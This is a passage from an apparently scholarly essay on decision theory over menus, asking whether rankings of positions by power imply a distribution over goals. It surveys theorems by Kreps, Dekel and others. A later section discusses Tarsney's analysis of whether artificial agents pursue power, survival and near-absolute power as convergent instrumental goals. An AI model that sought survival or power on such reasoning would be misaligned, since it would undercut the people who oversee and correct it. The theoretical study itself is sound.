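| Salad and burger | 3 − 1 = 2 | 5 − 4 = 1 |

When the temptation is mild, she eats the salad, but resisting the burger lowers her utility by 1. When it is strong, she eats the burger, so having salad on the menu doesn't help her.

The formula adds the best values under two tastes, u + v with a weight of 1 and v with a weight of −1. As Dekel and colleagues explain, Gul and Pesendorfer replace monotonicity with *set betweenness*, which requires the union of two menus to rank between them. This effectively limits the person to two tastes, one of which counts against a menu. Someone who might crave either sweet or salty food can break the rule. She may cope with a menu of a healthy snack and a sweet one, or a healthy snack and a salty one, but rank a menu of all three below either pair. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, later criticised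 set betweenness for ruling out too much.

People also give up options to influence others. Suppose a union will strike if it expects the governor to raise wages in response. She would give in to a strike, so she may be better off if the law forbids her to raise wages. The law leaves her with fewer moves, but preferring it doesn't violate monotonicity if we describe each position by the outcomes she can bring about. Without the law, she can choose between a strike that ends in higher wages and a strike that goes on. With the law, there is no strike. Neither menu of outcomes contains the other, so the axiom doesn't apply.

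A third reason to avoid options is that other people may later ask why you didn't take them. In *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), a physician must treat a patient who is equally likely to be one of two types. A test will raise the probability of type 1 to 0.6 or lower it to 0.4.

| Treatment | Benefit for type 1 | Benefit for type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
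| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

With only the first two treatments, she achieves 6 on average, 2 less than if she had known the patient's type. The experimental treatment raises her average to 6.5 but also raises the shortfall to 3.5. If she subtracts K times the shortfall from the value of each menu, she prefers not to have the experimental treatment whenever K is greater than 1/3. A physician whose ranking is monotone might also fear scrutiny. Cheung and Wang show that the ranking reveals only the smallest K that would explain it, which is zero unless she sometimes prefers a shorter menu.

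The dieter and the physician have good reasons to want fewer options, but neither thinks that having fewer would let her do more. The physician can treat her patients better with the experimental treatment, even if she would rather not have it. So people can reasonably break monotonicity when they rank positions by how much they would like to hold them, but it is harder to see why they would break it when ranking positions by power.

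An exception might be someone who measures a position by what its holder will actually achieve, given his weaknesses. She could think that a compulsive gambler loses power over his life when he gains access to the family savings. Her ranking could take the form of Gul and Pesendorfer's formula for people without self-control, in which a menu is worth the u of its most tempting item. Most people would probably say instead that the gambler has more power and uses it badly.

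### Tastes that count against a menu

When there are finitely many outcomes, we can drop both of Kreps's axioms and still get a sum over tastes if we allow some tastes to have negative weights. Gorno (2016), in *Additive representation for preferences over menus in finite choice settings*, proved this for every complete and transitive ranking of menus. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique give a short proof of his result by Möbius inversion.

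The calculation uses target shortfalls and inherited weights, as in Kreps's proof, except that we treat every menu as closed and work down from the longest to the shortest. Kreps's axioms guarantee that we can find suitable targets that need only positive weights. If a ranking breaks an axiom, a menu may inherit more than its target, and we then give it a negative weight to cancel the excess.

The ranking of the three keys, in which the full menu is best and all the others tie, shows how this works.

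| Sets | Weight inherited by each | Target shortfall | Weight of each | What satisfies its taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| {a, b}, {a, c}, {b, c} | 0 | 1 | 1 | The one missing outcome |
| {a}, {b}, {c} | 2 | 1 | −1 | Either of the other two outcomes |

The full menu satisfies all six tastes that have a weight, so it is worth 3 − 3 = 0. Any menu of two outcomes is worth 2 − 3 = −1, and any single outcome is worth 1 − 2 = −1. The sum reproduces the ranking, but only by penalising a menu for satisfying tastes that either of two outcomes would satisfy, and someone who needs three keys to open a safe is unlikely to think that way.

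We can represent a person who always prefers the shorter of two menus. We give her one goal for each outcome, satisfied by that outcome alone, and a weight of −1 on every goal. Her ranking still has the additive form, but she considers a position more powerful the fewer goals it serves. With a finite list of outcomes, the additive form alone excludes no ranking of menus. The restrictions come from requiring the weights to be positive, as they must be for us to read them as probabilities.

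Even the signs may depend on which tastes we choose. Dekel and colleagues give an example with five tastes, which we apply here to a governor's projects.

| Project | Taste 1 | Taste 2 | Taste 3 | Taste 4 | Taste 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Hospital | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Dam | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

One rule uses the first four tastes, with weights of 2, 5, −3 and 1. Another uses tastes 1, 2 and 5, with weights of −1, 6 and 3.

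| Menu | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| Railway, hospital | 9 | 11 |
| Railway, hospital, dam | 8 | 10 |
| Railway, dam | 7 | 7 |
| Railway | 6 | 6 |
| Hospital | 4 | 5 |
| Hospital, dam | 3 | 4 |
| Dam | 1 | 1 |

Both rules give the same ranking, but taste 1 counts for a menu under the first and against it under the second. So we can't tell from the ranking whether the person wants governors to be able to serve this goal.

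If menus contain lotteries and the ranking satisfies independence, the signs are unique. *Finite additive utility representations for preferences over menus* (Kopylov, 2009) shows how to count the positive and negative tastes directly from such a ranking.

Gorno points out that adding lotteries in this way doesn't restrict how a person may rank menus without lotteries, although further axioms might. Monotonicity is one example. If we extend the ranking of the three keys to lotteries with the same signed sum, it satisfies independence but breaks monotonicity. A menu of two lotteries, an even chance of a or b and an even chance of b or c, is worth −1, and adding an even chance of a or c lowers its value to −1.5. Any other extension that satisfies independence must also break monotonicity, because the two axioms together imply Kreps's consistency axiom, which the ranking of the keys violates.

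### Judging a menu by its worst-served taste

If we keep monotonicity and drop only the consistency axiom, we can avoid negative weights by changing the aggregator. Gorno and Natenzon show that any numerical measure of menus that never falls when we add options can take the form

V(A) = the lowest, over all tastes s, of the highest U(a, s) of any outcome a in A.

When there are finitely many outcomes, we can prove this by defining one taste for each menu B. Under this taste, every outcome in B is worth V(B), and every other outcome is worth as much as the full menu. The best outcome in a menu A is then worth V(B) if A lies inside B, and as much as the full menu if it doesn't. The lowest of these values across all tastes is V(A), because the taste for A itself gives V(A) and, by monotonicity, no menu that contains A is worth less.

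Taking the lowest best value across tastes works for the measure that rates menus of one, two and three outcomes at 1, 2 and 4, which no sum of best values with positive weights can reproduce. For example, the best value of the menu {a} is 1 under the taste for {a}, 2 under the tastes for {a, b} and {a, c}, and 4 under all the others, so the lowest is 1, which is the menu's rating.

Some notions of power do resemble this rule. A historian might judge a state by the weakest of its capacities to feed, defend and govern its people, because failure at any of them would bring the state down. She would see no gain in power when a starving state acquired a better army, but she could see a gain from the same army if the people had enough to eat. Her ranking breaks the consistency axiom if we treat armies and harvests as outcomes. We could try to restore the axiom by treating only complete futures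 for the state as outcomes, as with the keys. But the axiom can fail even for complete futures if power means being able to serve whichever goal the holder turns out to have, and she judges it by the goal he could serve worst.

Without the axiom, we can no longer use Kreps's method to discover her goals, because an option that adds nothing to a menu's value may still be much better for several goals than the existing options. Under the minimum rule, an option adds nothing if it doesn't help the goal that is served worst. The formula also has no weights that could be used as probabilities. It has a list of goals and a scale for each, and the scales must be comparable, since otherwise we couldn't say which goal is served worst.

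### Finding out what one wants

*A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation* (Ergin and Sarver, 2005) offers a less gloomy explanation of the same rankings, in which people have to think about what they want before they choose, and thinking takes effort. Ergin and Sarver report that Ergin had proved in 2003 that, with finitely many outcomes, a complete and transitive ranking fits this description if and only if it is monotone.

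One of their examples fits a governor who doesn't know what her province needs. Three possibilities are equally likely. A railway is worth 5 under the first, a hospital 5 under the second and a dam 2 under the third, and each is worth nothing otherwise. She can commission a partial study, which tells her whether one possibility of her choosing is true. The partial study costs 3 and a full study costs 4. The table adds up the value of her best choices under the three possibilities and subtracts the cost of the study.

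| Menu | No study | Best partial study | Full study | Value of menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway, hospital, dam | 5 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| Railway, hospital | 5 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Railway, dam | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Railway | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Dam | 2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

Adding a dam to the menu with only a railway is worth nothing, but adding it to the menu with a railway and a hospital is worth 1. This violates the consistency axiom because the full study is worth doing only when she has all three options.

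This model treats the possibilities as equally probable, so it does contain a goal distribution. But Gorno and Natenzon explain the same rankings without any probabilities. A defender of the argument about power therefore can't conclude that, when the number of outcomes is finite, every monotone ranking implies a goal distribution once we allow for the cost of thinking. The two models differ only in what people later choose from their menus, and a ranking of positions doesn't include those choices. The ranking doesn't determine the costs either. If the studies had cost 4 and 5, the values in the table would have been 7, 6, 5, 5 and 2, in the same order.

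We can tell these two sets of costs apart if menus include lotteries. If the governor can choose between a railway and an even chance of a hospital or a dam, her menu is worth 5.5 with the lower costs and 5 with the higher ones. But Ergin and Sarver give another example in which more than one set of possibilities and costs fits the same ranking, even when the menus contain lotteries. They get a unique answer by describing each way of thinking as a set of weights on expected-utility tastes and giving each set a cost. The person uses the set of weights that is best for her menu after subtracting its cost.

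Because the weights vary with the menu, the governor's ranking can violate independence. At the lower costs, a choice between a railway and a hospital is worth 7 and a railway alone is worth 5. Suppose a fair coin will decide whether she may carry out her choice or has to build a railway, and she must make her plans before the toss. A partial study would add only 2.5 to her expected value but still cost 3, so she doesn't commission one. This mixture of the two menus is therefore worth 5, the same as the railway alone, although independence requires it to be strictly better.

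Ergin and Sarver replace independence with *aversion to contingent planning*, the assumption that a mixture of two menus is never better than the better of the two. In their example, a coin toss decides between a seafood restaurant and a steak restaurant, and a diner may want to see how the coin lands before she thinks about which fish she would order. Someone who ranks positions by power could have a similar view if she thinks a position gives less power when its holder must work hard to learn how to use it.

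### Goals without agreed odds

Other people break independence because they like mixtures. Suppose three governors each have one option, a lottery between a railway, a hospital and nothing. Governor A's lottery gives a 0.9 chance of a railway and a 0.1 chance of a hospital. Governor B's swaps those chances, and governor C's gives the railway and the hospital a 0.4 chance each. If we judge each governor by the goal he serves worst, C comes first with 0.4, while A and B get 0.1.

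No positive weights on the two goals can put C first. If the weights are p and q, the values of A and B add up to p + q, so at least one is worth 0.5 × (p + q) or more, while C is worth only 0.4 × (p + q). Independence fails because A and B tie, but an even mixture of their options, which gives each goal a 0.5 chance, ranks above both.

The worst-case rule is an extreme member of a family that Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007) derived from weaker axioms in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity*. In their first model, a person considers a set of probability distributions over tastes and values each menu by the expected utility of the best choice from it under the least favourable distribution in the set. The set contains every distribution under the worst-case rule, and only one under Dekel and colleagues' additive representation with positive weights.

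| Range for the probability of the railway goal | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.4 |

C ranks first whenever a person's range extends from below 0.375 to above 0.625, so she can prefer C without being extremely pessimistic. If her range is 0.3 to 0.7, she satisfies all the other axioms, including Kreps's. Both goals have positive probability under every distribution she considers, so a gain for either goal always makes a menu better.

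Dekel and colleagues had asked for an example of sensible behaviour that their axioms exclude, like the one Ellsberg found for Savage's axioms. Epstein and colleagues offer the case of someone who knows that her picture of the future leaves out details that may matter. She may act as if a hostile opponent will fill in those details after she has chosen. Tossing a coin to choose between two options protects her only if the toss comes after the opponent moves, because the details that would ruin one option may leave the other intact. Epstein and colleagues conclude that she has reason to care about when the coin lands, which undermines the second step of the usual defence of independence.

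Their case carries over easily to power. A woman who has to rank governors in a province she knows nothing about may be able to list the goals they could have but have no idea how common each one is. Putting C first is a cautious response to her ignorance. Her ranking can be represented by a set of goal distributions but not by any single one. Calling her incoherent would require assuming that a coherent person always has definite odds, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

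With a range of 0.3 to 0.7, her caution gives the railway goal a weight of 0.7 when a railway is less likely than a hospital, and 0.3 when it is more likely. The weight switches where the two chances are equal. If the hospital goal had twice the stakes, it would switch where a railway was twice as likely as a hospital. The switch point therefore depends on the stakes, in line with Mononen's finding that departures from expected utility can help to separate probabilities from stakes. But it isn't enough to identify them, because the same ranking could come from someone who is certain that both goals are equally common and doubts only how much they matter. If that person thinks the stakes might be 1.4 for the railway and 0.6 for the hospital, or the reverse, multiplying by 0.5 gives the same weights of 0.7 and 0.3.

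In a second model by Epstein and colleagues, the person expects to still be partly uncertain when she chooses from the menu. She judges each item by its lowest value under several tastes that she can't tell apart. Suppose the governor will never learn whether her province needs a railway or a hospital. Each project is worth 0 in the worst case, but a coin toss between them is worth 0.5, so she gains from having the toss on her menu. This violates indifference to randomization, the mildest of the axioms about mixing, so Dekel and colleagues' theorem about unique tastes doesn't apply and we can't use it to find out which goals she has in mind.

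### Goals that only break ties

Continuity can fail when some goals matter only after others have been settled. *Lexicographic Expected Utility with a Subjective State Space* (Higashi and Hyogo, 2008) describes a woman who used to love peanut butter but has developed an allergy to it. She prefers a menu with an orange and peanut butter to one with the same orange alone, in case the allergy goes away. But she considers that possibility infinitely less relevant than the quality of her orange, so she would give up the peanut butter for an orange that was even slightly more likely to be sweet. She prefers the better orange however small the improvement, but her preference reverses when the improvement reaches zero, which continuity doesn't allow.

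Higashi and Hyogo replace continuity with a weaker condition on ties. They also assume that only finitely many possibilities matter to the person for any given menu. If the ranking is also monotone, it can be represented by an ordered list of sets of positive weights on tastes. The person compares two menus using the first set, moves to the second only if the menus tie, and so on. As in Dekel and colleagues' model, the weights aren't unique, and Higashi and Hyogo avoid calling them beliefs.

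A general might rank countries first by how well they can defend themselves and then, among those equal in defence, by everything else they can do. No ordinary goal distribution fits this ranking. If the other goals had positive probability and stakes, a large enough gain in them would outweigh a small enough loss in defence. If either were zero, those goals couldn't break ties.

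## What if some positions cannot be compared in power?

Kreps starts from a complete ranking, as do Dekel and colleagues. This means that for any two menus, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them. But many people, if asked whether a chief justice or an admiral has more power, will decline to put either first and will also decline to call them equal. We can check this by giving the admiral one more ship. If she and the chief justice had been equal in power, the extra ship would put her ahead, so someone who still declines to rank them didn't consider them equal.

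In the argument about power, coherence includes completeness, which means that a person ranks every pair of positions. If she can coherently leave some pairs unranked, we need to know how much of a goal distribution we can still infer from her ranking.

### Ranking by inclusion

The most cautious way to rank positions is by inclusion. Position A has at least as much power as position B if A offers every outcome that B offers, and more power if it also offers something else. If each offers something the other lacks, they stay unranked. This rule ranks 12 of the 21 pairs of menus when there are three outcomes, but only about 11 per cent of pairs when there are ten.

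The rule doesn't mention goals, but it ranks A at least as high as B exactly when A is at least as good as B for every goal of the form "obtain this outcome". If A contains B, every such goal that can be met from B can also be met from A. If A lacks some outcome in B, the goal of obtaining that outcome can be met from B but not from A.

Other lists of goals produce the same ranking, provided that each outcome is the sole favourite under at least one goal. The ranking by number of outcomes has the same requirement, so a person who ranks by inclusion has to count just as many kinds of goal. But she doesn't have to give them any particular weights. One person might give the hospital goal a million times the weight of the railway goal, and another might do the reverse, and both would agree with every comparison she makes.

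With a shorter list of goals, unanimity can rank two menus even when neither contains the other. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, calls this ranking "effective freedom" and illustrates it with Kamala, a fan of Bollywood films. On some nights she wants dancing and no fights, and on others she wants fights and no dancing, so her two tastes rank four films in opposite orders. Under both tastes, a menu of the first and last films in that order is better than a menu of the middle two, because it includes her favourite of the four.

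Nehring and Puppe leave even more menus uncompared, ranking two menus only when one contains the other. They describe their rankings as "silent about trade-offs". Even so, each ranking expresses unanimity among a list of two-grade tastes. The later *Subjective States and Revealed Preferences* (2018) takes a similar approach to complete rankings of finite menus. According to that paper, any dominance relation derived from such a ranking has a unanimity representation. The list of tastes isn't unique, but the ranking determines how short it can be.

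Nehring and Puppe also distinguish *possible* preferences from *probable* ones. A goal may count because it is reasonable, even if the person is certain that nobody will ever have it. She would then treat adding an option that serves only this goal as an improvement. If we turned her list into a weighted sum, the goal would need a positive weight, which could not be its probability, because that is zero.

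They suggest that a compromise between two goals on the list should also be on the list, a condition that fits reasonable goals better than probable ones. Suppose someone thinks that any two of the railway, the hospital and the dam give as much power as all three, but that one alone gives less. Her ranking fits three goals, each of which values two of the projects at 1 and the third at 0. The goal halfway between "railway or hospital" and "railway or dam" values the railway at 1 and the other two projects at 0.5. Under this compromise, adding the railway to a menu of the hospital and the dam improves the menu, but in her ranking it adds no power. Her ranking is therefore compatible with a list of goals that governors might actually have, but not with a list of reasonable goals that includes every compromise.

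### Families of weightings

Some rankings use partial information about weights, which puts them between inclusion and a complete ranking. Suppose three governors each have a single lottery between a railway, a hospital and nothing. Governor Ash's lottery gives a 0.9 chance of a railway and a 0.1 chance of a hospital. Governor Birch's chances are 0.7 and 0.3, and Governor Cole's are 0.4 and 0.4. A woman ranking the governors gives the two goals weights that add up to 1, but she isn't sure what the weights should be. She therefore puts one governor above another only if that governor ranks higher under every weighting she considers reasonable.

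| Weight on the railway goal | Ash | Birch | Cole | What she can rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 | Nothing |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.34 to 0.66 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.4 | Birch above Cole |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.42 to 0.58 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.4 | Ash and Birch above Cole |
| Exactly 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.4 | Ash, then Birch, then Cole |

In general, there is a family W of weightings, and

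A is at least as good as B if and only if V_w(A) ≥ V_w(B) for every w in W,

where V_w(A) is the sum of the best values in A under each taste, weighted by w.

When there are finitely many expected-utility tastes, we can derive the family by dropping completeness from the additive theorem and keeping the other axioms. As before, we describe each menu by its list of best values. Mixing two menus averages their lists, so independence implies that only the *difference* between two lists matters. This step requires independence to hold in both directions for "at least as good as". If two differences are gains, so are their sum and any positive multiple of either. The gains therefore form a cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the overlap of half-spaces, each with a flat boundary through zero. Each half-space corresponds to one weighting, whose weighted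 sum is positive or zero on that side, and monotonicity rules out negative weights.

Completeness adds that for every difference, either it or its reverse is a gain. Unless every menu ties, the cone of gains must then be a half-space, which leaves only one weighting. Without completeness, the axioms still imply that weightings exist, but they don't narrow them down to one.

*Subjective States Without the Completeness Axiom* (Kochov, 2020) studies rankings that are incomplete but transitive. Kraus and Sagi (1999), in *Inter-temporal Preference for Flexibility and Risky Choice*, use such rankings to explain why people value flexibility at all. Their diner can't yet rank fish against pasta. She also wants to be consistent over time, meaning she won't later pick something she was willing to give up earlier. Kraus and Sagi show that she will then value menus that keep both dishes. Unlike Kreps's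 diner, who acts as if she were unsure what she will want, she keeps both because she hasn't made up her mind. Kraus and Sagi note that their representation doesn't require her to assign probabilities to her future tastes.

Foster reports that Kenneth Arrow argued in 1995 that a usable concept of freedom "must lead to a complete ordering", and obtained one by giving each possible preference a utility function and a probability. Foster suggests checking such a measure against a range of probabilities, following Truman Bewley's model of people who don't have definite odds. A range with only one member gives Arrow's complete ranking, while a range that includes all possible probabilities gives effective freedom, which requires every preference to agree.

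A family of weightings therefore contains less information than a goal distribution, because it doesn't determine a single weighting and each weighting in it is still a product of probabilities and stakes.

### Goals drawn at random

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) starts from ignorance about goals instead of from a ranking. Writers on artificial agents often claim that power is a *convergent instrumental goal*, meaning that it is useful for most final goals. Tarsney wanted to state this claim precisely and see how much of it he could prove.

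He describes a position as a decision tree that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Each path through the tree ends in one of finitely many outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice. Each strategy gives each outcome some probability, so it amounts to a lottery, and the set of these lotteries is a menu in the sense of Dekel and colleagues. Because the agent may randomize between strategies, the menu already includes all mixtures of its items.

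The agent maximizes expected utility, and a random process determines its utility function. Tarsney assumes three things about the process:

- It is *symmetric*: exchanging the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability unchanged.
- It is *regular*: no region of possible utility functions with positive volume has zero probability.
- The agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes.

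Many distributions meet these conditions. A ranking of positions is *weakly* convergent if, under every such distribution, the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two positions as the lower-ranked one. It is *strictly* convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and *absolutely* convergent if the agent does so with probability 1.

Tarsney proves that inclusion is strictly convergent. If a larger menu has a lottery that a smaller one lacks, some utility function prefers that lottery to everything on the smaller menu, and so do all utility functions close enough to it. Regularity gives this set of utility functions positive probability. No utility function prefers the smaller menu. For absolute convergence, the larger menu must contain the smaller one in its *interior*, meaning it also contains every lottery close enough to a lottery on the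 smaller menu. Whatever the agent wants, it can then improve on the best lottery from the smaller menu by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Some familiar comparisons fit these definitions, at least roughly. An agent that survives can do nothing and get the same lottery as if it had been destroyed, so survival never removes options from its menu. Free information doesn't either, since the agent can ignore it. But Tarsney admits that most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so one menu rarely contains all of another.

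To rank more positions, Tarsney lets us relabel the outcomes before comparing menus. If one governor can guarantee only a railway and another only a hospital, neither menu contains the other, but someone who knows nothing about their goals has no reason to call either more powerful. Tarsney claims that inclusion after relabelling is weakly convergent, and that being in the interior after relabelling is strictly convergent. Both claims are wrong as he states them. A counterexample uses three posts, each with a single lottery.

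| Post | Railway | Hospital | Dam |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Y | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Z | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Suppose nearly every agent cares only about getting one particular project, with each project equally popular, and the few remaining agents have goals of every other kind. This distribution meets all three conditions. Agents who want the railway or the hospital prefer X to Y, so about two thirds of all agents choose X, even though the posts differ only in their labels. If we widened Y's menu slightly in every direction, these agents would still choose X.

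Tarsney's proof assumes that a menu and any relabelled version of it are equally likely to win. This is true if the relabelling swaps outcomes in pairs, because repeating the swap restores the original menu. His proofs work if only such relabellings are allowed. But relabelling turns X into Y only if all three outcomes rotate in a cycle.

The example also shows that we may be unable to rank positions by how many goals favour them, even after fixing a goal distribution. About two thirds of agents prefer X to Y, two thirds prefer Y to Z, and two thirds prefer Z to X. This is Condorcet's voting paradox, with goals in place of voters. If we compare the positions by the expected value of the best choice each offers, all three tie, because relabelling never changes an average over a symmetric distribution. The average avoids the cycle by including how much each agent gains, so we also have to put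 the stakes of different goals on a common scale.

### Why no complete ranking works for every distribution

Tarsney's main negative result doesn't depend on relabelling. He proves that no complete ranking of positions is even weakly convergent. His example compares two positions, described here for three projects. An official with a *veto* strikes out one project, and a fair draw decides between the other two. An official with a *boost* picks one project, which then has a 3/5 chance of winning, while each of the others has a 1/5 chance.

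| What the official wants | Veto | Boost |
|---|---|---|
| To avoid one project, with the other two equally good | 1 | 0.8 |
| To get one project, with the other two equally bad | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An official who is easy to please prefers the veto, and one who is hard to please prefers the boost. The distribution over goals for each kind of official can be symmetric, since any of the three projects may be the one that stands out. Neither distribution is regular, but adding a small proportion of all other goals makes both regular. The official then almost certainly takes the veto under one distribution and the boost under the other. A complete ranking must put one position at least as high as the other, but under one of these distributions the official is much less likely to choose that position.

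Averaging over goals doesn't settle the comparison, because which position has the higher average also depends on the distribution over goals. Many distributions treat all outcomes alike, and they don't all give the same position the higher average.

Tarsney considers a numerical measure that would settle the comparison. It takes the highest probability the agent can give each event, or set of outcomes, and averages these probabilities over all events. With three projects there are eight events, including the impossible one and the certain one. The veto scores 0.6875 and the boost 0.65, so the veto ranks higher. But each score is also an official's chance of success when their goal is equally likely to be any of the eight events. The measure completes the ranking by choosing one goal distribution from the family, and an official who is hard to please would still take the boost.

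He concludes that any notion of power we derive without reference to how agents get their goals must either leave some positions unranked or fail to predict which ones agents choose. The second possibility matters for the argument about power because a ranking can have purposes other than predicting choices. For example, someone could rank the veto above the boost without claiming that most agents would choose the veto.

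### Near-absolute power

Tarsney makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power has every lottery on its menu, so its position ranks above all others by inclusion. Absolute power needn't come at anyone's expense. In one of Tarsney's examples, friends order a pizza together, and each is so deferential that whoever suggests a topping will get it, so all of them have absolute power over the pizza.

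Near-absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power. Suppose a position lets its holder secure any outcome with probability 0.99, and we score outcomes under each goal from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The position is then worth at least 0.99 under every goal. An agent whose present position is worth 0.5 would give it up for a 51 per cent chance of the more powerful position and a 49 per cent chance of its worst outcome.

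Tarsney therefore thinks convergence could predict a good deal about artificial agents with superhuman abilities, if they can realistically gain this much power. It would predict much less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't come close to that much power and seeking power is often costly. The exception identifies the top of the scale but doesn't help us compare the veto with the boost, or an admiral with a chief justice.

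### Does a forced choice complete the ranking?

A defender of the argument about power might reply that people can't leave positions unranked forever. A woman who has to choose between two offices will accept one, and her choices will complete the ranking.

Suppose she gives the railway goal a weight of anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, so she can't rank Governor Ash's office against Governor Cole's. She has to take one and takes Cole's, perhaps because of a coin toss or a shorter commute. Now suppose Ash's chance of a railway falls from 0.9 to 0.88. Ash's office is now worse than it was under every weight in her range, but its value still runs from about 0.33 to 0.65, so she still can't rank it against Cole's 0.4. She chose Cole's office without judging that it gave more power or that the two offices were equal.

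The defender could object that she might give up Ash's office for Cole's, then give up Cole's for the worse version of Ash's, and end up with an office she considers strictly worse than the one she started with. But she can avoid this without deciding which office gives more power, by remembering what she has given up and refusing any office that is worse than one of those. The consistency condition in Kraus and Sagi's model similarly restricts what a person may later choose without determining how she ranks the options she couldn't compare.

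Even if her choices form a complete ranking, there may be no single weighting that produces it. Kraus and Sagi assume that people's actual choices are complete and transitive and agree with every comparison they could already make. Then an option's overall value never falls when its value rises under some of the person's utility functions and falls under none, but the overall value need not be a weighted sum of those values. For instance, the woman could judge each office by its lowest value in her range. This is the cautious rule of Epstein and colleagues, which no single weighting can reproduce.

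If her choices also satisfy independence, they follow a single weighting, which must come from her original range. Arrow's demand has most force when a ranking has a practical use. A committee that sets the salaries of several hundred posts by their power can't toss a coin for each pair, and it may need a rule that its critics can check. It could settle on equal weights for that reason. The members could still deny that this definite weighting showed which posts are more powerful, and they could adopt a weight of 0.4 next year without changing their minds about any governor's goals.

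## Do measures of power that mention no goals fit the theorems?

A committee ranking several hundred posts might prefer a rule that leaves goals out, since nobody could accuse it of favouring some goals over others. The simplest such rule counts the outcomes that each post's holder could bring about. Researchers who study artificial agents use another, called empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions determine what happens next. Turner and colleagues' measure does use goals, and provides an example of a ranking whose goal distribution is explicit.

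### Counting the options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, showed that three axioms leave only one way to rank menus by the freedom they offer, which is to count the options. For a transitive ranking, the axioms are:

- *Indifference between no-choice situations*: all menus with a single outcome tie.
- *Simple expansion monotonicity*: a menu of two outcomes is better than a menu of just one of them.
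- *Strong independence*: adding the same new outcome to two menus doesn't change their order.

The proof builds up from the shortest menus. A railway alone ties with a hospital alone, so if we add a dam to both, {railway, dam} ties with {hospital, dam}. Repeating this step shows that all menus of the same length tie. And since {railway, hospital} is better than {railway}, adding a dam to both shows that a menu of three outcomes is better than a menu of two, and so on for longer menus.

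Many sets of tastes fit the ranking of menus by number of options. One such set has a goal for each outcome, with all goals equally likely. If there are n outcomes, a menu with k of them satisfies a randomly drawn goal with probability k/n, so the number of options is n times the holder's chance of success.

None of the three axioms mentions goals. But if each outcome has its own goal, the first axiom gives all the goals equal weight. Suppose a woman declines to say whether a hospital matters more than a new set of stamps, and so ranks a menu with only the hospital equal to a menu with only the stamps. She has then given the two goals the same weight.

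The weights also depend on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose one town offers its residents a train to the city and another offers a bus. Each menu has one option, so the towns tie. If the second town's buses come in red and blue and we list them separately, its menu has two options and the towns no longer tie.

| List of outcomes | Options in train town | Options in bus town | Chance that a drawn goal is for the train | Chance that it is for a bus |
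|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train, bus | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Train, red bus, blue bus | 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The bus town now offers more freedom, although only the list of options has changed. This follows from strong independence. The train alone ties with the blue bus alone, so adding the red bus to both makes {train, red bus} tie with {blue bus, red bus}. A traveller who doesn't care about colour would prefer the first menu. His ranking breaks strong independence, but it satisfies both of Kreps's axioms and fits two equally likely goals, one for the train and one for any bus. To choose between his ranking and counting options, we have to decide whether anyone's goals depend on the colour of a bus.

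### Counting only what differs

Economists have tried to fix the count. Ryan (2012), in *Freedom of Opportunity*, describes a rule that Pattanaik and Xu proposed in 2000. Given a judgement about which options are similar, we sort a menu into the fewest groups whose members are all similar to one another, then count the groups. If red and blue buses are similar and neither is similar to the train, the two towns tie again.

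When similarity divides the outcomes into separate classes, this rule gives the chance of satisfying a goal drawn at random from a list with one goal per class. But similarity often doesn't divide outcomes this way. A tram is like a bus because both run along the street, and like a train because both run on rails, but a bus is not much like a train.

| Menu | Fewest groups |
|---|---|
| Tram | 1 |
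| Tram, bus | 1 |
| Tram, train | 1 |
| Tram, train, bus | 2 |

A bus adds nothing to a menu containing only the tram, but it adds one group to a menu containing the tram and the train. This violates Kreps's consistency axiom, so no set of goals with positive weights can produce this ranking.

Ryan also describes a rule by Puppe and Xu that compares two menus by pooling their options and counting how many from each menu would make the pool worse if removed. The menu with more of these options ranks higher. Suppose one menu offers a train, another offers a red bus and a blue bus, and travellers don't care about colour. Only removing the train would make the pool worse, so the train ranks above the two buses. But the two buses tie with the red bus alone, because removing either colour would make no difference, and the red bus ties with the train, because removing either would make their pool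 worse. The ranking isn't transitive, so none of the theorems apply.

A third approach measures the *range* of a menu. Ryan reports that Marlies Klemisch-Ahlert described options by numerical features and assumed that an option adds something to a menu if it lies outside the options already there, and nothing if it lies between them. A complete, transitive ranking with these properties satisfies Kreps's axioms, and we can use his Theorem 2 to find which goals could lie behind it. One possible set contains the goals under which an option's value is a weighted sum of its features. For example, if a hotel has rooms at 10 and 30 degrees, a room at 20 degrees adds no range. The ranking fits a group of guests who each want their room as hot or as cold as possible, but the group can't include anyone who would most like the room at 20 degrees.

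### POWER and its explicit distribution

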